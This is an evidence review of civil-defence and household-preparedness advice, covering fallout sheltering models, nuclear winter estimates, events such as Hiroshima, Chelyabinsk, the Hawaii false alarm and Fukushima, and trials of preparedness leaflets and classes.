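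A better comparison is between people who shelter and people who drive away. Lawrence Wein of Stanford and two graduate students modelled a bomb on the National Mall in Washington, including the traffic. Wein (2010) put deaths from the immediate effects at about 80,000, which no advice about fallout would prevent. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Study Calls for Sheltering-in-Place in the Event of Nuclear Attack* gives 54,600 later deaths among survivors with access to a vehicle if 10% of them shelter in a basement and the rest drive off, and 23,100 if 90% shelter.

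The difference is 31,500 lives for a change of 80 percentage points, or about 390 lives per point. If the relationship is roughly linear, a guide that persuaded an extra 10% of these people to shelter would save about 4,000 of them. That is a large number for a leaflet, but far below the totals in headlines about sheltering.

The old instruction to duck and cover can still prevent some blast injuries, because people who go to the window after the flash may be standing behind the glass when it breaks. In the 2009 study, as many as 750,000 people in Washington were inside the area where windows would break with enough force to hurt someone. Buildings in a dense city may also block much of the heat and initial radiation. Buddemeier and Suski (2011), in *Improvised Nuclear Device Case Study*, reported that this shielding might cut the range of a possibly lethal initial dose from about 1,200 yards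 to between 500 and 700.

### All-out war

In a large war, fallout shelter would still save many people, but more of the deaths would come from other causes. A 1979 study on Atomic Archive by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, examined several cases, including an attack on missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports. People near the bases would have only a few minutes to find shelter. In the damaged towns, rubble would block the streets, the water pressure would be gone and many emergency vehicles would be wrecked. Some people would also be in the path of fallout, and if their building caught fire they might have to choose between staying inside and going out into the radiation.

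The OTA also collected government estimates of American deaths from an attack on cities and industry. The highest was 155 to 165 million, out of a population of about 220 million, if every weapon exploded at ground level and nobody took protective measures. The estimate fell to between 110 and 145 million if people used existing shelters near their homes, and to between 40 and 55 million if most city dwellers had left before the attack.

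Using nearby shelters would therefore save between 10 and 55 million people. This is hundreds of times as many as in the single-city models, but at most about a third of those who would otherwise die, compared with more than nine-tenths of fallout casualties in the Livermore study. The share is smaller because many more people would be within reach of blast and fire, and a basement that stops gamma rays may still collapse or fill with smoke. Evacuation would save many more people, which supports Kearny's view that city dwellers needed to leave, provided they had as many days to do so as he expected.

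All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how people die. Most estimates of the time calculated deaths from blast pressure, assuming that a larger share of people would die at 5 psi than at 2 psi. Some physicists in the 1980s modeled spreading fires instead and concluded that the usual estimates of deaths were probably far too low, because fire would kill many of the people counted as injured. If they were right, ordinary shelter would also be less useful.

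In 1983 a British Medical Association inquiry compared the Home Office's casualty estimates with much higher ones from Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, a campaign group, and judged the higher ones more realistic. The Home Office and the campaigners disagreed on how many people a given blast pressure would kill, how many would suffer burns, and how well British houses would keep out radiation. The association also concluded that the health service could not cope with the casualties from even a single one-megaton weapon. Someone who survived in a fallout room with a serious burn would therefore probably not get hospital treatment.

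The single-city advice also assumes that the rest of the country is intact. People would stay inside for a day, hear on the radio which way to go, and find buses, clinics and food outside the fallout area. After an all-out war, they might emerge into a region with none of these.

### Nuclear winter and famine

The estimates above count deaths in roughly the first month. A large war could kill many more people later by damaging harvests. Burning cities would produce soot, and very intense fires could lift some of it into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke from the air. The soot could stay there for years and block sunlight, which would cool the land and shorten or ruin growing seasons far from the war. Scientists began warning of this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

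Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. They assumed that international trade in food would stop. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory had modelled the fires from an India–Pakistan war and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. The two groups disagree mainly about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

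Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the question. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), sets out four cases for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll for any case. It found large gaps in knowledge at almost every step: how much fuel modern cities contain, whether rubble burns like standing buildings, how much soot rain would remove, and how markets and governments would react to a bad harvest. These uncertainties add up, so the final estimate of famine is less certain than any single step before it.

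Some of the committee's findings suggest a milder outcome than the older studies did. Many of those studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's arsenals contain, and some assumed that a country would use all of its weapons, when about half is more likely. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the committee wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and focus less on the extremes. These findings don't justify dismissing the danger. Kearny went further than the committee in the 1987 edition of his book, calling an unsurvivable nuclear winter a discredited theory, but a survivable one could still kill billions through famine.

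Sheltering protects people from fallout, which lasts for weeks, but not from famine caused by a climate disrupted for years. Suppose that sheltering lowers a person's risk of death from fallout by 50 percentage points, but that three-quarters of those who survive the fallout later starve. Sheltering then lowers the overall risk of death by only 12.5 points, unless the survivors have large food reserves or find other ways to produce food. Many of the people at risk of starvation would also live in countries that no weapon had hit. They might never be exposed to dangerous fallout, so advice on sheltering would not help them.

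## What people did in real emergencies and false alarms

Studies with volunteers and test explosions can show how well a shelter works, but only real emergencies and false alarms can show what frightened people do. Learning from these events requires asking separately whether people knew the advice, whether they followed it, and whether it helped. Hardly any event provides evidence on all three. In Nagasaki, shelters protected nearly all of the very few people who were in them. Phones across Hawaii received an order to take shelter, but no missile came, so the false alarm couldn't show whether sheltering would have helped. Every country involved also had regions that could still send help, and none of these events came close to threatening humanity's survival.

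### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Hiroshima and Nagasaki had air-raid shelters and sirens, but neither city was under a raid alert when its bomb exploded. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government inquiry, reported in *The Effects of the Atomic Bombings* that the Hiroshima bomb exploded 45 minutes after an all-clear, and that residents had stopped worrying about small groups of planes. In Nagasaki, the authorities cancelled a raid alert at 8:30. The bomb exploded at 11:02, seven minutes before the next raid signal. The city's tunnel shelters had room for about 30% of the population, or at least 50,000 people, but only about 400 were inside. They escaped injury unless they were in an entrance shaft.

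A few of these tunnels were very close to ground zero, the point directly beneath the explosion, so they are strong evidence that a good shelter works. Some of the 400 may have been in parts of the city where they would have survived anyway.

Glasstone and Dolan, in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the standard American handbook on the subject, give estimates of civilian deaths by distance:

| Distance from ground zero | Killed in Hiroshima | Killed in Nagasaki |
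|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.6 miles | 26,700 of 31,200 (86%) | 27,300 of 30,900 (88%) |
| 0.6 to 1.6 miles | 39,600 of 144,800 (27%) | 9,500 of 27,700 (34%) |
| 1.6 to 3.1 miles | 1,700 of 80,300 (2%) | 1,300 of 115,200 (1%) |

Advice could have saved the most people in the middle ring, which held more than half of Hiroshima's population. The handbook's chapter *Biological Effects* reports that the average distance at which half of the city's school personnel survived was 0.45 miles for those indoors and 1.3 miles for those outdoors. The area in which a person would probably die was therefore about eight times as large for people outdoors.

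This is a fairly good comparison, because few of these people had chosen their position for safety. Nearly all the city's schoolchildren were working outside that morning, clearing firebreaks. In most other emergencies, the people who take shelter are more cautious than those who don't, and may differ from them in other ways.

Concrete buildings gave even better protection. Glasstone and Dolan cite a study of 1,600 people who were in such buildings between 0.3 and 0.75 miles from ground zero, where 90 to 100% of people in the open died. In buildings with moderate damage, 14% died outright and 47% reported no injury. The real difference in death rates between people indoors and people in the open was smaller, since some of the injured must have died later. Wooden houses were much more dangerous because they collapsed suddenly under heavy roof tiles, and fire then reached many of the people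 trapped inside.

Survivors' injuries understate how often collapsing houses broke bones. Only about 4% of survivors had fractures, and one hospital found a single broken thigh bone among 675 patients. Glasstone and Dolan explain that people with broken legs couldn't get away from the fires.

Evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki supports some of the simplest Cold War advice. The Survey describes a man about 6,500 feet from ground zero whose cap protected the top of his head from burns, and it found that light-coloured clothing reflected some of the heat. Flying glass caused injuries as far as 15,000 feet away, nearly three miles. In Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, which reproduces the Survey's conclusions, the investigators wrote that shelters can protect those who reach them from anything but a direct hit, but that all defensive measures would be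 "ineffectual palliatives" against a full and sustained attack.

### Broken glass in Chelyabinsk

The closest thing to a mass trial of *Duck and Cover*'s drill happened on 15 February 2013, when an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Chelyabinsk region of Russia. People saw a brilliant flash, and 90 to 150 seconds later the blast wave arrived and broke about 10% of the windows in the city of Chelyabinsk, according to the paper *Chelyabinsk event*. Anyone who knew that a blast follows a flash had plenty of time to move away from the glass.

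Kartashova, Popova and colleagues (2017) reported in *Chelyabinsk event* that 1,613 people sought medical help and hospitals admitted 69 of them. Most had been cut by glass, had fallen or had been hit by objects. In a telephone survey of 500 residents, 2% said they had been injured. In a city of 1.1 million, that would be about 22,000 people, most of whom never saw a doctor. But 2% of 500 is only ten people, so the true number could easily be half that estimate or nearly double it.

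The Planetary Society's *What was the Chelyabinsk meteor event?* attributes most of the injuries to people going to the window to see what the flash was. This is plausible, but the hospital figures are broken down by type of injury, not by what the patient was doing beforehand. *Study of injuries from the Chelyabinsk airburst event* (2018) found that the share of people injured was highest near the asteroid's path, and that the mix of cuts and bruises didn't vary with distance from the path.

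The evidence for ducking itself is an anecdote. In The Moscow Times' *What to Do if Something Explodes in Russia* (2013), the writer Irina Ratushinskaya describes a teacher who saw her pupils rush to the windows and ordered them under their desks. The pupils were unhurt, but the teacher, who was opening the glass doors between classrooms, went to hospital with multiple cuts.

Ratushinskaya concluded that people should get out into the street, where others can help and advise them. She wrongly argued that a room with smashed windows protects no better against radiation than the open air. A building with broken windows can still shield people from fallout. Going outside to look at the vapour trail did no harm in Chelyabinsk, but going outside after a ground-level nuclear explosion could be fatal.

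### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a state employee in Hawaii mistook a drill for an attack and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to seek immediate shelter and added "This is not a drill". Officials posted a correction on social media after 13 minutes, but took 38 minutes to send one to phones. A real missile would have arrived within about 12 to 15 minutes.

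MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) reported that the state had already told residents to go into a building or other substantial structure when the siren sounded, and to keep 14 days of supplies. It also described one Honolulu family who went to the guest bedroom, then decided that the ground floor would be safer.

Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, counted what 207 people had told journalists about that morning. They recorded 136 as taking protective action and concluded that most had reacted appropriately. But the 136 include people who phoned or texted relatives:

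| What people said they did | Number out of 207 |
|---|---|
| Tried to shelter in the building they were in | 43 |
| Called or texted to warn others | 23 |
| Called or texted to express their feelings | 22 |
| Packed emergency items | 17 |
| Gathered family members | 16 |
| Tried to leave a building for shelter elsewhere | 15 |
| Left an open space to find shelter | 12 |
| Took no action | 16 |

The three kinds of sheltering add up to 70 people at most, or about a third. Another 18 said they hadn't known what to do, and seven of those who did nothing thought nothing could be done. These are probably undercounts, because the journalists didn't ask everyone the same questions, and someone who hid in the bathroom may not have mentioned it.

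According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, a survey of residents by Sarah DeYoung and colleagues also found that most respondents first looked for more information, which disaster researchers call milling, rather than sheltering. Gissing and Avci thought that 64 of the 207 people they studied may not have checked the warning at all. The others listened for sirens, searched websites, turned on the television or asked someone, and only three called the authorities.

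*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes of Hawaii's false missile alarm and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. During the alarm, people passed on the warning, tried to verify it and expressed fear. Complaints about not knowing how to take shelter became a theme only afterwards, perhaps because people had been too busy to complain. The search selected tweets by words such as "missile and Hawaii", so some of the writers were probably not in Hawaii.

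Most of these people looked for shelter because of the alert, not the state's earlier advice, so they don't count towards *a* in the lives-saved product. A guide could have told many of them things they didn't know, such as which room to use and how long to stay. Whether sheltering would have helped depends on where a missile would have exploded, and a false alarm provides no evidence of that.

### Milk at Chernobyl, evacuation at Fukushima

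The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive iodine over pastures in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Cows ate the grass, children drank the milk, and the iodine collected in the children's thyroid glands. The main radioactive form of iodine loses half its activity every eight days, so less than a thousandth is left after 80 days. Avoiding local milk for a few months would have been enough to prevent this exposure.

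Most Soviet families weren't told this in time. In the National Academies' *Exploring Medical and Public Health Preparedness for a Nuclear Incident* (2019), the radiation communication researcher Steven Becker quotes the World Health Organization's view that if they had acted on it, most of the increase in thyroid cancer would probably not have happened. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation later counted about 19,000 cases by 2015 among people from the affected regions who had been under 18 at the time, and attributed roughly a quarter to the accident. Treatment usually works, so timely advice would have prevented thousands of cancers but far fewer deaths.

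Poland's government acted faster. It restricted fresh milk and within days gave protective iodine to more than ten million children. Poland had no similar wave of cancers, but less fallout had reached it, so we can't tell how much these measures helped. All-hazards advice leaves out specific dangers such as contaminated milk. A family with stored tinned food and a radio would still have given its children fresh milk unless someone on the radio told them to stop.

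After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, many people left areas where the government had told them to stay indoors or had given no instruction. The government quickly ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the damaged plant to leave, and three days later told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. Morita, Nomura and colleagues (2018), in *Demographic transition and factors associated with remaining in place*, reconstructed what happened in Minamisoma, a city of about 71,000 people with parts in both zones. Eleven days after the disaster, 11% of the population was still there. The share remaining was 1.1% in the evacuation zone, 12.5% in the stay-indoors zone and 12.6% in the rest of the city, which was under neither instruction.

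The instruction to stay indoors thus kept hardly anyone at home. Morita and colleagues suggest that it may even have led people to leave sooner. Nearly the same share of people left in the rest of the city, which gives this idea little support, though they lived farther from the plant and had less reason to go. The figures come from about 20,000 residents who attended radiation screening between July 2011 and April 2013 and recalled their movements. People who had died by then, or had moved away for good, are largely missing from the data.

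Staying indoors was also hard to keep up. Deliveries to Minamisoma stopped because lorry drivers were afraid to enter, and the mayor appealed for help on YouTube. Household stocks would have helped, but three days' worth would have run out long before the instruction to stay indoors ended.

The hurried evacuation around Fukushima killed people whom the radiation would probably not have harmed. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness. Koichi Tanigawa and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2012 that more than 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or soon after the evacuation, from causes such as cold, dehydration and interrupted treatment. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found in 2013 that death rates among residents of five Minamisoma nursing homes rose to 2.7 times their earlier level. The ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.9 across the homes, which suggests that the quality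 of care during and after the move mattered a great deal. Evacuating can therefore increase a frail person's risk of death, making *r* negative in the lives-saved product, even when a healthy adult would find the same journey merely unpleasant.

### Empty shelves in 2020 and a day without power in 2025

Unlike the other events, COVID-19 gave households weeks of warning, and many used the time to buy supplies. Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith studied British scanner data, in which households record their purchases, and found large jumps in demand for staples and household supplies just before the lockdown of March 2020. Few people bought very large amounts. Demand jumped mainly because more households than usual bought these products, while the amount they bought on each trip rose only slightly. If 30% of households buy pasta in a week instead of the usual 20%, sales rise by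 half, and a supermarket that restocks for normal weeks runs out.

This supports the case for storing food early, which New Zealand's officials had made before 2000. Households that already had two weeks of food could isolate without shopping and left more on the shelves for others. It is hard to say whether this saved lives, because nobody assigned some families to stock up and others not to. In the British data, the wealthiest households increased their buying most. They were also more likely to be able to work from home, so a lower infection rate among them wouldn't show that the extra food had helped.

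At the end of February 2020, the US Surgeon General urged people to stop buying masks, but in early April US health authorities recommended cloth face coverings. Preppers who already owned masks were better placed than people who had waited for official advice.

The Iberian blackout was a mild test of the 72-hour kit, which the European Union had recommended a month earlier. Power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal shortly after midday on 28 April 2025, and most customers had it back by the next morning. Card payments and cash machines stopped working in many places, and mobile networks gradually lost service as their backup batteries ran down. News reports described people gathering around car radios and buying up battery radios, torches and bottled water. In these anecdotal reports, cash and news were consistently the first things people missed. Most taps kept running, although buildings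 that rely on electric pumps could lose water on the upper floors.

The deaths reported during the blackout in Spain involved dangers that a supply list can overlook or even add to. A family of three in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator, a woman in Madrid died in a fire apparently started by a candle, and a woman near Valencia died after her breathing equipment lost power. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that deaths in New York City rose by 28%, or about 90 people, during the blackout of August 2003. Few of them can have died for lack of food, since the power was out for only a day or so. In a short blackout, advice to keep generators outdoors and arrange backup power for medical equipment would probably save more lives than advice to store three days of food.

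### Checking first, and turning to neighbours

People in several of these events wanted confirmation before they acted. In Chelyabinsk they went outside to ask one another what had exploded, and in Hawaii they opened social media or listened for a siren. Seeking confirmation is sensible before a hurricane, when people may have days to prepare, but it can use up all the time available before a missile arrives. Guides can account for this by telling people to go to the best nearby room first and check from there. The false alarm in Hawaii may have made the problem worse, since DeYoung's respondents said they would be less likely to trust a future missile warning than a tsunami warning.

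People nearby also gave much of the first help. In one anecdote from Ratushinskaya's column, flying glass injured 35 people at a Chelyabinsk radio factory, and their colleagues took them to hospital because the phones weren't working. When England's health service asked for 250,000 volunteers in March 2020, about 750,000 people applied within a week. The record from Hiroshima is more mixed. More than 2,000 members of the civil defence corps reported for duty the day after the bomb, but a priest, Father Siemes, described uninjured people hurrying past the wounded, concerned only for their own families. By his account, no organised rescue party appeared for 30 hours.

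Fear of radiation can drive helpers away for much longer. The number of hospital nurses in the Fukushima area fell by 40% between March 2011 and September 2012, according to a Japanese nursing association's figures cited by Becker. Some hotels turned evacuees away, and some clinics refused to treat people without a certificate that they had not been exposed.

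## Surveys and trials of whether guidance changes behaviour

In a Belgian survey, almost every household had heard of emergency kits, but fewer than one in five had even part of one. Such surveys measure how many people say they have prepared, but not how many prepared because of a guide, which is the factor *a* in the lives-saved product. Measuring that requires trials that compare people who received the guide with similar people who didn't. Most trials so far have tested classes and counselling rather than leaflets. Some of the classes seem to have changed what people do, but none of the 17 studies in the main review measured deaths.

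### Knowing about a kit and having one

The Belgian figures come from a YouGov survey published in June 2026. Most households had no plans to make a kit, according to The Brussels Times. Nearly nine in ten households were familiar with the idea, but YouGov said this awareness was often superficial. A stricter question in a Red Cross survey in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north, gave a much lower figure. Only 4% of people there had a complete kit, according to Belga's *Most Flemings see value in emergency kits, but few have one at home*.

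Results from different countries are hard to compare because the questions differ. YouGov's *Prepping* (2025), a survey of 1,030 Danes aged 25 or over, found that about 60% had done something concrete at home to prepare for a crisis. That is about fifteen times the Flemish figure, but someone who has done one concrete thing may be far from owning a complete kit. American figures vary even within one paper. *The Effectiveness of Two Interventions for Improving Knowledge of Emergency Preparedness* (Alper, Gargano and colleagues, 2025) cites research that 40 to 50% of American households have a kit and a plan, but also gives a national preparedness rate of 25%.

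The same paper reports a rate of only 18.8% among members of the World Trade Center Health Registry, which follows people exposed to the September 2001 attacks. Alper and colleagues suggest that surviving one disaster may make people feel less vulnerable to the next.

DutchNews' *Half Dutch households now have an emergency kit at home* (2026) reported that half of households had a kit or were putting one together, up from 15% in 2024. The government had sent a leaflet to every household in between, but the respondents, who were members of a broadcaster's panel, gave more credit to wars abroad and heavy snow. They may be wrong about their own motives, and the leaflet may have told worried people what to buy. The rise alone doesn't show how much was due to the leaflet and how much to the news.

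Lack of interest only partly explains the gap. Belga's *Red Cross Flanders launches emergency kits* reported that about 70% of people in Flanders would like a kit and more than half find it hard to assemble one. The Red Cross responded with a ready-made kit and sold around 15,000 in a region of nearly seven million people. The Luxembourg government (2026) published its own national survey, and Prime Minister Luc Frieden said that people need to know how to act as well as be informed.

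Some people can't afford to prepare. Gondola's *Zorgarmoede* (2026) reported on an Ipsos study in which more than one in four Belgian adults didn't always have enough money for products such as toothpaste, shampoo and sanitary towels. Three-quarters of those affected didn't know help was available. Someone who can't always afford toothpaste is unlikely to set aside three days of food, though the study wasn't about emergency kits. A free kit might help this group, but a better booklet would do little.

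### What people believe about nuclear attack and radiation

Kristyn Karl, a political scientist, and Ashley Lytle, a psychologist, surveyed more than 3,500 Americans about nuclear weapons. On average, respondents thought a nuclear explosion on American soil was about as likely as not, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Americans Perceive Likelihood of Nuclear Weapons Risk as 50/50 Tossup* (2019). Some may have meant that they had no idea, since Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that people often answer "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty rather than a probability of 50%.

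People who thought an attack more likely were also more willing to plan for one, look for information and take steps to prepare. Both measures come from the same questionnaire, so the result doesn't show that frightening people would make them prepare. Cautious people may both worry more and plan more. Among adults under 38, those who used more media were also more apathetic about nuclear topics, and apathetic people looked for less information. Karl and Lytle found no such link with media use among older adults.

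They also describe a common fatalism, the belief that a bomb in New York would kill everyone there, so there is no point in thinking about it. In the lives-saved product, this means believing that *r*, the fall in the chance of dying, is zero. The Livermore calculations show that this is badly wrong for a single 10-kiloton explosion. Before telling these readers which room to use, a guide has to explain that many people would survive the blast.

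Doubts about shelter are also common among people who live near a reactor. Matsunaga, Orita and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of the implementation of stable iodine prophylaxis by parental guardians*, surveyed parents and other guardians through 26 kindergartens near the Genkai nuclear power plant in southern Japan. They analysed answers from 1,172 people in the zone extending 30 kilometres from the plant, where the first official instruction after an accident would be to shelter. Of these, 39.2% thought sheltering would probably or certainly not reduce their radiation dose. Another 43.8% thought it probably would, and only 17% gave a plain yes.

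The Japanese government estimates that a standard wooden house cuts the dose from outside the body by about 60% (a protection factor of 2.5) and a reinforced concrete one by about 90% (a factor of 10). Staying indoors with the ventilation off also cuts the dose from inhaled or swallowed material by about 30%. The doubters were mistaken, though people in wooden houses had some reason to think the protection modest. About a third of the guardians overestimated iodine tablets, believing that they protect against every radioactive substance.

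More than four-fifths of respondents had never taken part in a nuclear drill, and 58% didn't know of a public shelter they could go to. If people near a reactor hold these views, they may not follow an instruction to stay indoors. After the Fukushima accident, most residents left the part of Minamisoma where they had been told to stay indoors.

### Why self-reports mislead

Genkai also illustrates the gap between what people say they want and what they do. In the survey, 83% of guardians wanted iodine tablets for their children in advance. Residents of the zone had been able to apply for them since 2019, but few had, and younger people were especially unlikely to. The questionnaire may have raised the 83% figure by describing the tablets to people who hadn't heard of them and mentioning a sweet jelly that even newborns could take easily.

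People may also count things they never bought for an emergency. A household with a full larder can truthfully report three days of food, but the food may be gone when the power fails. Respondents who know what the authorities recommend may exaggerate their preparations. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk awareness and preparedness of the EU population* describes a gap in Belgium between feeling prepared and being prepared. People who set themselves a high standard may instead understate how prepared they are. In a University of Latvia survey that Euronews cites, only 8% felt prepared, but some of the rest probably had a torch, tinned food and bottled water at home.

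Exaggeration distorts a trial's results less if both groups exaggerate equally. Suppose that 40% of one group and 30% of the other have stored water, and that an extra 10% of each group falsely claim to. The difference is still 10 percentage points. But people who take a class on preparedness learn which answers the researchers hope to hear. If the class makes them more likely to claim water they don't have, it will seem to work even if nobody stores more water. Assigning people to the class at random doesn't remove this problem. Researchers would have to inspect the supplies in people's homes, or at least ask for photographs.

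### Seventeen studies of classes, counselling and other help

Amberson, Heagele and colleagues (2024), in *Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household disaster preparedness*, reviewed 17 studies with 6,149 participants. Twelve of the studies were randomised trials. The researchers had tried classes, group discussions, telephone counselling, films and computer programs, and a few had handed out supplies. Where possible, Amberson and colleagues combined the results into an average effect:

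| Outcome | Randomised trials | People | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies | 2 | 403 | Odds ratio of 6.12 | 0.13 to 284.37 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 1,316 | 0.96 standard deviations | −0.15 to 2.08 |
| Behaviour | 6 | 1,343 | 0.53 standard deviations | 0.16 to 0.91 |

The effect on supplies is given as an odds ratio. The odds of having supplies are the share of people who have them divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the group that received help divided by the odds in the comparison group. If 18% of the comparison group have supplies, a ratio of 6.12 implies that 57% of the group that received help do. But the confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 3% to 98%, so the programme could leave people less well supplied than the comparison group or equip nearly everybody. One of the two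 trials found a large benefit and the other found none.

For knowledge and behaviour, the effect is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.53 means that the average person who received help did better than about 70% of the comparison group. The average effect is larger for knowledge than for behaviour, but only the interval for knowledge includes zero; the interval for behaviour is above it.

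The results for supplies and knowledge are better described as inconclusive, although Amberson and colleagues write that they observed no effect. Both averages point towards a benefit, but the studies were too few and too inconsistent to establish whether it is real.

The positive result for behaviour is also uncertain. Amberson and colleagues rated its certainty as very low, the lowest grade on their scale. Only three of the six trials found an effect. Across the whole review, nine of the twelve randomised trials had a high risk of bias, for reasons such as self-reported results and participants dropping out.

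Three of the six behaviour trials were also about protecting women from violent partners. Amberson and colleagues included such studies because the preparations, which include packing a bag, hiding some money and agreeing on a code word for asking a friend to call the police, resemble those for other disasters. But a woman who fears an attack this week has a much stronger reason to pack a bag than a family reading about floods. Only one of the 17 studies dealt with war, and none dealt with nuclear attack.

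In their review, Amberson and colleagues counted mass campaigns, websites and posted leaflets as control conditions, along with no help at all, because they were asking whether classes and counselling work better than the information anyone can already get. Suppose that 10% of people store water without any advice, 25% after a leaflet and 40% after a class. A trial comparing the class with the leaflet would find a benefit of 15 percentage points. It would find the same benefit if the leaflet had no effect and the class raised the share from 10% to 25%. The review is therefore not evidence that leaflets fail.

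### A brochure and a phone call in New York

In a New York trial, Alper and colleagues tested the city's pocket guide, *Ready New York: Preparing for Emergencies*, with 705 members of the World Trade Center Health Registry. They sent half of them the guide, and the other half had a phone call of about 15 minutes that covered the same advice. Staff asked ten yes-or-no questions about plans and supplies two months before the guide or call and again two months after it. The questions were about what people had done, such as choosing a meeting place or storing water, although Alper and colleagues call the result "knowledge".

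Scores rose by 17% in both groups, from about 5.6 to 6.5 out of ten. Alper and colleagues counted someone as prepared only if they scored nine or ten, so the average participant still fell well short. The largest gains were in plans that cost nothing. The share with a meeting place outside the neighbourhood rose by about 70%, from a little over a fifth. The share with three days of drinking water rose by only 9%, but about 70% had reported having it at the start, so there was less room to improve.

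Alper and colleagues conclude that the brochure and the call worked equally well. Equal gains would also appear if neither had worked and something else had raised both scores. The first interview may have done so, since a person asked whether the family has a meeting place may then choose one. Participants had also learned which answers counted as good. The trial ran from February 2019 to August 2020, so COVID-19 could have prompted some people to stock up, although the results were similar before and after March 2020. The trial had no group that received neither brochure nor call to show how much scores rise without them, so the 17% can't be credited to the brochure.

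The trial also had smaller faults. Staff assigned people alternately instead of at random, and a programming error led them to put 68 people in a row in the brochure group. Nobody checked whether people had read the brochure. The result still suggests that a phone call, which takes far more staff time, adds little to a brochure for people who have agreed to join a study.

Governments could run a better test cheaply by posting a booklet first to randomly chosen districts, then surveying people everywhere before sending out the remaining copies. National surveys before and after a campaign provide weaker evidence. The UK government (2026) questioned 10,791 people between February and May 2026, some months before it launched Be Ready. If a later survey finds more people prepared, the cause may be the campaign, but it may also be a war or a bad winter, as in the Netherlands.

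### Help from neighbours and nurses

The clearest comparison between a leaflet and personal contact is a trial with Latino adults in Los Angeles, which David Eisenman and colleagues reported in 2009. One group received pamphlets, a shopping list and cards for a family communication plan by post. The other received the same materials at an hour-long discussion led by trained health workers from the community. According to Amberson and colleagues, 80% of the first group and 95% of the second had stored water after three months, and the figures for food were the same. The discussion made no clear difference to whether people had medicines, a radio, a torch or a first-aid kit.

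A gain of fifteen percentage points is worthwhile, but it is based on self-reports, and nearly a quarter of participants had dropped out by then. Eisenman and colleagues also recruited people through their acquaintances, so participants may have come from a few unusually close social circles.

Researchers have tried longer programmes in places recovering from disasters. In Nepal, Courtney Welton-Mitchell and colleagues ran a three-day programme after an earthquake, with local stories, practical exercises and a free supply kit. In Haiti, Leah James and colleagues ran a three-day group programme that combined preparedness training with mental health support and helping one another. Alper and colleagues report that it increased preparedness and reduced symptoms of anxiety and post-traumatic stress. But the people who measured the results had also led the sessions, so participants may have wanted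 to please them.

Personal contact is hard to provide on a national scale. If a class raises the share of households storing water by 15 percentage points but reaches only 10,000 households, 1,500 more will store water. If a booklet raises the share by one point across Ireland's 2.2 million households, 22,000 more will. A weak effect on every household can therefore lead more of them to prepare than a strong effect on a few, but neither the review nor the New York trial can rule out that the weak effect is zero.

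Giving people supplies avoids having to persuade them to buy their own. Heagele, Samuels and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Nurses Taking on Readiness Measures (N-TORM)* with 31 people in New Jersey who were medically frail or cared for someone who was. A nurse helped each participant fill in a booklet with an evacuation plan, medical details and contacts, then gave them a kit worth $118.25. The average preparedness score rose from 5.5 to 20.2 out of 41.

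Much of this increase was automatic, because the nurse repeated the questionnaire in the same session, just after handing over the kit. The questionnaire gives points for owning supplies and extra points for keeping them together in a kit, so a participant could have gained many points without learning anything. The study had no comparison group and couldn't show whether the kits were still complete six months later. It was designed to test whether the sessions were practical, and it found that they were. Giving every Irish household a kit at that price would cost about $260 million, so a government would probably have to limit them to people who are frail or poor.

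Heagele had interviewed 33 elderly or frail survivors of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey in 2012, and judged only five to be adequately prepared. All five had attended an earlier version of the programme, a free class that offered a kit to people who did the homework. The class may have prepared them, but people who go to such classes are probably more careful to begin with.

### Fear, confidence and the wording of messages

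Karl and Lytle found that people who feel more at risk say they are readier to act, so more frightening guides might do more to change behaviour. Research on other subjects gives this some support. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on messages meant to frighten people into safer behaviour, many of them about health. The average effect was positive but small, at 0.29 standard deviations. Messages worked better when they also assured people that they could carry out the advice and that it would help, and when they asked for a single action rather than a repeated one. On this evidence, it should be easier to persuade people to buy a torch than to replace their stored water every year.

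A small experiment at Yale in 1965 shows why instructions matter. Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening booklets made students keener to be vaccinated, but few went for an injection. Among students who also received a campus map and help in planning when to go, about 28% were vaccinated, compared with 3% of those without a plan. The students presumably already knew where the health centre was, so it was deciding in advance how to fit a visit into their week that helped them.

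This suggests that nuclear guides should ask readers to write down which nearby building they would run to from home and from work. The effect may not be as large as at Yale, though, because students could get their injection within days, while a family might never need its chosen basement.

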